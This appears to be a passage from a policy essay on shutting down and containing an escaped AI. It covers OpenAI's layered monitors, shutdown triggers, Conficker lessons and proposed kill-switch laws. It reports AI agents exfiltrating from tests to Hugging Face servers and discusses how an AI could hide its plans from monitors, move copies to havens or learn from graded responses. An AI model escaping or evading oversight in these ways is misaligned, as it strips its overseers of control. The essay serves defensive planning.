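Early action is most attractive just after an AI escapes. Gruetzemacher calls this the "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable AI operates independently but still relies on computers and networks that people can identify. Coverage might be nearly complete at first, then fall as the AI makes copies elsewhere. When coverage is falling, c′(t) is negative, and immediate action is best under the timing rule even if the AI is not growing.

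The Hugging Face incident shows how little time there could be to act. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's servers only three days after they reached the internet. Until then, stopping the test would have removed nearly everything they had.

Defenders might also act early to protect a critical target, such as a water system, even if the AI survives elsewhere. The current and former officials in RAND's exercises looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was behind an attack. Smith and colleagues list hardening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Hardening a water system need not spoil a later strike, because it reveals little about how defenders find the AI's copies, though isolating a data centre reveals more.

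These players needed such options because they did not know who had attacked. In the scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and officials learn only a week later that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. Players who suspected China wanted to deter it militarily, while those who suspected an AI wanted China's help to lock down networks. Players thought it would be very hard to do both, so an early strike on China could make it harder to act against an AI if an AI was responsible. Players worried about further attacks also leaned towards more aggressive and disruptive measures.

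### The case for holding back

Defenders who strike today can strike again in four weeks. In the 10% example, a second strike that still reached 95% would leave about 3% of today's assets, compared with 7% for a single late strike. So the case for waiting depends on how much the first strike would weaken the second.

If the surviving copies learned enough to reduce the second strike's coverage to 80%, the two strikes together would leave 12%, and waiting would be better. The two plans break even when the second strike's coverage is 87.5%. This threshold doesn't depend on the growth rate, as long as the first strike doesn't change how fast the survivors grow, because both plans give the AI the same four weeks.

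Garantex's daily wallet changes and the quick return of OpenAI's agents to the internet suggest that defenders could lose much of their coverage. After an early strike, they may also lose their ability to monitor the AI's communications. Striking the copies together gives them less time to warn one another.

Waiting until all defenders can strike together is easiest to justify when the AI is already widespread, grows slowly and has not noticed that they are searching for it. Without a date for the strike, waiting is hardest to justify because it can turn into never acting. Defenders could set a deadline in advance and agree to strike sooner if the AI approaches a critical target or the share of it they can reach stops growing.

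### Automatic shutdown at AI companies

AI companies have concentrated on the earliest stage, when a model is still running on computers they control. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a monitoring system with several layers. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and written reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

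OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting such activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the activity, so the pause could come about an hour after detection. The system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

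People still make the final decision. OpenAI says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company repeated this aim in a September letter to two members of Congress, but did not provide the logs they wanted from the July incident. Anthropic has focused more on testing whether its monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown, Axios reports, although its system can delay risky actions and alert staff.

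Under the 30-minute rule, uncertainty is enough reason to stop a model, and staff can let it continue only if they have proof that it is safe. This is sensible when a pause does little harm, as the false-alarm calculation suggests. But the rule works only where monitoring is running. Fortune (2026) reported that before the incident OpenAI had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", which did not include the tests in which the agents escaped. An AI that knows about the monitors might also keep its plans out of its written reasoning.

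### Fixed triggers and human judgement

A fixed trigger is a condition, set in advance, that causes a shutdown. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safety limits. Gruetzemacher recommends similar "circuit breakers" for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can follow. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected.

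If an AI deliberately resists control, people would authorise each of his escalating measures and keep that measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure, because a false alarm could be catastrophic. He allows a possible exception, with an extremely high threshold, if the loss of control has left people unable to carry out the shutdown themselves.

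Officials who have rehearsed a crisis want clearer triggers for action. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France had to respond to criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. The scenario involved human misuse, but the same delay could easily occur with a misaligned AI.

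Writing a usable trigger for action is difficult. OpenAI's policy sets a "critical" level of hacking ability, which requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". After the Hugging Face breach, an expert told Fortune (2026) that this wording left room to dispute whether the models had reached that level.

OpenAI used a more cautious test two weeks later. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out critical abilities in its next model, Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and kept many research tasks paused until they met stricter security standards. It then confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and released it on 3 September with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The test led to more safeguards and some delay but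 did not prevent the model's release.

Companies can also change their own triggers for acting. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to halt development of their most advanced models if the risks passed set limits. The pledge had no strict legal backing (Fortune, 2024). By July 2026 the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to a report by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk (covered in Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

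Governments have started to add legal powers, but somebody still has to decide to use them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model in the EU, Constantin reports. In the United States, two members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene when a model takes dangerous actions that its developer did not expect, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI模型失控引白宫关注，国会议员提出AI紧急关停法案* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Reuters report. The company would have to disable or slow down several technical processes rather than press a physical button, according to the German broadcaster DW.

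Automatic triggers suit a model on its developer's own computers, where coverage is high, the model may act quickly and a pause can be reversed. They are less suitable once copies are running elsewhere, because shutting down the one copy that sets off an alarm could warn the others weeks before a joint strike against them all is ready. People who know about the wider plan need to decide whether to shut that copy down.

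#### Would anyone press the button?

Even with a working switch and clear evidence, the people in charge might hesitate. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* argues that a shutdown would immediately and visibly hurt customers, employees and shareholders, while the disaster it prevents might never have happened anyway. Each short delay to gather more evidence seems reasonable, but the delays add up until the decision is made in a panic or too late. As Hurricane Katrina approached New Orleans in 2005, the mayor held off ordering a mandatory evacuation until the day before it arrived, and more than 70,000 people could not get out.

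The essay's main example is the OpenAI board's firing of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which the board reversed within days under pressure from staff and investors. A reader commenting below the essay argues instead that the board lost because it never gave a convincing reason, and the essay concedes that the board explained its decision badly. A shutdown backed by published evidence might therefore survive similar pressure.

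OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 supports both views. One team had seen warning signs in late May, but OpenAI began stopping the test runs only on 19 July, almost eight weeks later. Once it understood what had happened, it paused the use of its most advanced models in research whenever they could run code or reach the internet, suspended one type of training on its next models for two weeks, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI says this caused great cost and delay. But most of these measures affected research, and switching off a product that millions of people use would be harder.

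Outside pressure can also favour a pause. In October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to keep OpenAI's pause in place until independent oversight existed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

Second Thoughts proposes giving the decision to an independent body, probably in government. This body would work like a range safety officer, who can destroy a rocket that veers off course without asking the people who built it. The European exercises suggest that governments may have conflicts of interest too. The state in the scenario had publicly funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. Officials also had to rely on the company's own assessment of the risk.

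Whoever decides to shut down a widely used model will need practice as well as authority, because the shutdown may involve dozens of separate services run by more than one company. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages, and Microsoft switched it off 16 hours after release. A week later, the company accidentally turned Tay back on during testing.

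## How to coordinate a response

In early 2009, companies, volunteers and domain registries around the world had a few weeks to organise a joint defence against Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of Windows computers. Conficker built an ordinary botnet for one or more people whom the defenders never identified. But the defenders faced many of the problems that joint action against a distributed AI would raise, and they left a frank record of what went wrong.

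### Conficker, 2008 to 2010

Conficker appeared in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used, but many computer owners had not installed the update. Like the backup system in GameOver Zeus, it made each infected computer calculate 250 domain names a day and try to contact them for instructions. The defenders had to block all 250, because the author needed to register only one.

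At first, one security company, Support Intelligence, registered 500 domain names a day at its own expense, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010). Piscitello worked for ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide. A similar effort against another botnet, Srizbi, had lasted only about two weeks before the money ran out and the operators regained control.

On 3 February 2009, staff from ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and the companies that ran .com and four other large domains met in Atlanta and agreed to share the work. ICANN waived its fees, and China's registry quickly agreed to block the worm's .cn names. By 12 February the group, which became known as the Conficker Working Group, had registered every name the worm would generate over the next ten days.

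Conficker's author responded within weeks. From 1 April, a new version would generate 50,000 domain names a day across about 110 country domains, such as .fr and .in, and each infected computer would try 500 of them. The computers could also pass updates directly to one another. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned report for the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members of the working group, which had less than three weeks to recruit registries in more than 100 countries.

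ICANN had never tried to reach all the country registries in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong. Most of these registries had no formal relationship with ICANN and answered to local law, as SecurityWeek notes. Some refused to block names without a court order, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The great majority cooperated, and 1 April passed without an update. But the group's worldwide defence covered only one control route, and a week later the author used another, the direct links between computers, to install a spam program and fake antivirus software.

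#### What the group achieved

Nearly all the members interviewed thought they had stopped the author from using the botnet for a major attack. This is hard to confirm, because the author may never have planned one or may have been scared off by the publicity. The Rendon Group also suspects that the author did not try very hard. The members' group made mistakes too. In March it failed to register two or three domain names, which let more computers upgrade to the new version. In all, nearly a million computers upgraded.

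The blocking seems to have made Conficker much harder to contain, but not more widespread. The number of internet addresses showing the new version fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. Older versions were more common, and about seven million computers were still infected with some version in October 2009. One member called the clean-up an "absolute failure". Many owners could not or did not update Windows, and nobody had the money or authority to repair their computers for them.

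Governments contributed little. One member described the US government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". This was slightly unfair, since it funded the research institute whose analysis of the worm the group relied on. But staff from the government's computer emergency team joined the mailing list only in mid-March, and most members who discussed it found that officials took information without giving any back. Members disagreed about how much more government involvement they wanted. Some thought that US government leadership would have politicised cooperation with other countries, and China's quick response to the group gives that view some support.

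### The "Robot Insurgency" exercise

RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise examined how the US government might manage a much worse crisis. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with players acting as the senior officials who advise the President on national security. Each two-hour session had two turns, one before the players learned that AI agents were behind a deadly cyberattack and one after. By the second turn, the agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

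Current or former officials, including seven who had held very senior posts, filled 17 of the 50 places in the four sessions. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

Players found it hard to choose partners until they knew who had attacked. If terrorists were responsible, for example, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. So they asked for ways to trace AI agents to their developer or owner, tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and capture a copy of the AI and study it quickly. Some doubted that the government could do this alone, because most AI experts work for private companies.

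They also wanted plans, which they thought the government lacked, for warning the public, reaching other governments at short notice, shutting down vulnerable infrastructure without endangering residents, and developing AI defences during an attack. Some wanted rules for fighting an opponent that exists mainly in computers. All four groups thought they would need China's help against such an AI and wanted a private channel to Beijing in place before a crisis. They also wanted to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency. A channel might make both cooperation and deterrence easier, since Chinese officials could otherwise mistake American emergency measures for preparations to attack.

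Everyone in the exercise played an American official, so the exercise is useful evidence of what American officials would ask for, but weak evidence of whether China would answer or whether the plans would work.

### Grading the measures in advance

Participants can agree more quickly in a crisis if they have already decided which measures suit which threats. Gruetzemacher sorts his containment measures into three classes by how much critical infrastructure they disrupt, with separate versions for an AI that resists control and for an accident.

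| Class | Against an AI that resists | Against an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: up to one facility | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic off switches, human approval of key decisions |
| 1: significant restrictions | Shutting down networks and data centres, with help from other countries | Emergency orders from regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2: widespread shutdown | Cutting off power and industrial production | Joint shutdowns in several countries |

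Higher classes of response need approval from more senior people, and Class 2 needs the highest political authority and very strong evidence. Gruetzemacher expects few cases between Class 0 and a broad Class 1 response. An AI that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread to many, so officials may have to go straight from dealing with one company to dealing with dozens.

Graded measures give an AI that can learn from each step and move elsewhere a chance to do so. The classes are probably more useful for deciding who may approve each measure than as a sequence to follow. Once an AI has spread, defenders might do better to prepare a Class 1 action in secret and skip the smaller steps.

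### What a joint action needs

Participants first need **a shared list of assets**. Researchers could calculate Conficker's domain names from its code, but no code would reveal where an AI had hidden its copies and money, so defenders would have to combine records from cloud providers, banks and police forces, each of which sees only some of the assets. Competing companies may be reluctant to share such records. The Conficker group dealt with this by keeping its data on servers at Georgia Tech, a university members regarded as neutral. The list would also contain mistakes. Conficker's domain names sometimes matched those of real websites, including one owned by Southwest Airlines, and the group had to check each match before blocking it.

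The hardware partly determines how much of an AI such a list could cover. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technology for 35 measures that governments could use to halt dangerous AI work. It rates 15 as highly ready, meaning that no technical obstacle remains, 12 as medium and eight as low. Governments could already track shipments of AI chips and inspect data centres. Chips that securely report their own location, and controls on consumer computers, are much further off. A list could therefore cover large data centres long before it covered household devices. Barnett and his co-authors think it might be "effectively impossible" to track down a rogue AI that had spread widely.

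**Secrecy** becomes harder as the group grows. The Conficker group grew so quickly that in mid-March 2009 it split into smaller teams, with about a dozen people making the main decisions. By late March the main mailing list still had at least 300 people on it, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it. ICANN sent each country registry a list of the names in its own domain, and defenders against an AI could divide information in the same way. A cloud provider needs to know which accounts to close and when, but not the rest of the plan.

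Planners also need **communications that the adversary cannot read**. Piscitello found that the Conficker group did not consistently encrypt or sign sensitive messages. A capable AI might break into ordinary email, so planners would need separate devices, tested contact details and a way to confirm that a message came from a colleague.

**Simultaneous action** was easier to arrange against Conficker because its code contained a deadline. Against an AI, defenders would have to choose a date and keep to it. A large model can copy itself over a fast connection in little more than an hour, so if one provider acted two hours late, the model could have time to copy itself elsewhere. The operation against GameOver Zeus worked partly because the team had prepared for every layer of the botnet before starting.

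Each participant also needs **legal authority** in its own country. Piscitello notes that waiting even one day for a court order can hamper a response when the list of targets changes daily. After Conficker, ICANN created a faster process that lets registries of general domains, such as .com, request a temporary exemption from their contracts while they deal with a threat. The process removes one source of delay but cannot override national law.

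**Clean-up** may require different powers from the initial strike. Police removed Emotet by sending an update to infected computers, but defenders cannot do this everywhere. Rodney Joffe, who led the Conficker group for a time, complained in 2009 that a Canadian law against running programs on computers without the owner's permission also stopped defenders from sending out repairs. Infected USB drives could also put Conficker back on newly cleaned computers, and a stored copy of an AI's weights could similarly be used to restore the AI after a clean-up.

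**Continued watch** is hard to sustain because it has no obvious end. Nearly all the country registries agreed to keep blocking Conficker domain names until the end of 2009, but some then indicated that they would stop. When the Rendon Group asked members what advice they would have given themselves a year earlier, the most common answer was to prepare for a longer effort. One member thought the Zeus malware had grown so large partly because everyone was working on Conficker. Several suggested a paid staff of two to five people to handle routine work. Against an AI, the watch could include the identity checks that Barnett et al. propose for cloud providers, financial services and online work platforms. These would make it harder for surviving copies of the AI to earn money and rent new computers.

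### When one participant stays out

Conficker shows how much one absent participant can matter. Suppose the 50,000 daily names were spread evenly across 110 country domains, and all but one of the registries blocked theirs. About 455 names would remain available. Each computer tried 500 of the 50,000 names, so it had a 1% chance of trying any particular one. The author could have reached nearly 10% of the computers that day by registering ten of the available names, or about 99% by registering all 455. Blocking 99% of the names would have given very little protection against an author willing to register the rest.

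An AI that has to run on somebody's hardware may gain less from one safe haven. Suppose it has 1,000 copies, with 100 at each of ten cloud providers, and nine providers remove theirs on the same day. If the remaining 100 copies grow by 20% a month, they will take almost 13 months to get back to 1,000. If the tenth provider has room for only 150 copies, and the others keep the AI out, the AI can't grow past that number.

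The tenth provider matters more if the AI knows that this provider will stay out. If the AI moves 500 more copies there before the strike, the other nine providers can remove only 400 of the 1,000. So when defenders decide whom to recruit, a participant's spare capacity can matter more than the number of copies it hosts today. A provider may also profit by refusing to help, since the AI would be a paying customer. Russia's ship registry gained tankers in a similar way when European navies began to board ships flying false flags.

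Stored weights are closer to the Conficker case, because someone could restart the AI from a single copy in a country that refuses to search for it, even after every other country had finished searching.

### Delay, leaks and vetoes

Recruiting more participants raises coverage but usually delays the response. If an AI's copies doubled every three days, their number would grow 128-fold in the three weeks that the Conficker group had. A smaller group that could act immediately might leave fewer surviving copies, even if it reached a much lower share of them.

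The risk of a leak also rises with the number of people who know the plan. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of exposing it during the preparations. The chance of a leak is then about 11% with 12 people and 95% with 300. In the earlier timing example, waiting four weeks was worthwhile only if the AI had less than about a 30% chance of discovering the plan. To stay below that limit, no more than about 35 people could know the plan.

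A plan that needs everyone's agreement gives each participant a veto. If each of 20 countries has a 95% chance of joining, the chance that all 20 join is only 36%. If the operation can go ahead with any 18 of them, the chance rises to 92%. Up to two countries could then remain as havens, and planners would have to accept that or find ways to stop the AI from moving there.

The Conficker group worked by consensus, and one member said that anyone forced to do something would simply have quit. Consensus suited this task because blocking a domain name was a small burden. A company asked to close a data centre, or a government asked to cut off its own banks, would have much stronger reasons to refuse.

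Preparation can reduce these difficulties. A few companies controlled most of the domains that early versions of Conficker used, so defenders could achieve a lot before recruiting anyone else. Starting with large cloud providers may have a similar benefit. If a small group prepares the action and gives others short, specific instructions close to the date, fewer people can leak the plan. But those who hear late will have less time to obtain court orders, so they need legal authority in advance.

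### Who could order a shutdown in late 2026

The European Commission can already restrict or recall AI models in the EU. In the United States, the main proposal for a new shutdown power is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an emergency order. The Department of Homeland Security would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down the most powerful systems. A company that defied a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to *Congress introduces AI kill switch bill after OpenAI cybersecurity incident*.

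The bill was not yet law in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, wants Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take their seats in January. President Trump threatened before the midterm elections to veto Democratic legislation, but *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) points out that AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties. As of May, the British government had not approved an amendment proposing emergency shutdown powers, according to TechRound.

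Until the American bill passes, much of the response depends on companies. Brendan Steinhauser, whose advocacy group supports the bill, told Computer Weekly that no law guarantees developers can shut down their own most powerful systems. OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies only to systems it runs, and the pledge companies made in Seoul in 2024 covers the development of new models, not the removal of escaped ones.

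Critics think the proposals leave too much undecided. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what they would switch off and when doing so would be justified. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision.

The American bill is aimed mainly at developers, so it would be most useful while an AI was still on its developer's computers. Once copies were running elsewhere, somebody would need authority over the cloud providers, data centres and private owners hosting them, and permission to clean those computers afterwards. The EU's power over a model on its market does not obviously provide either.

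None of these measures sets up a joint operation between countries. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework leaves out international coordination, although he thinks a country could manage a widespread incident only with help from others or by violating their sovereignty. An order under the American bill might stop a developer's servers within hours, but copies on a foreign provider's servers could keep running until that provider, or a court or ministry with power over it, agreed to act.
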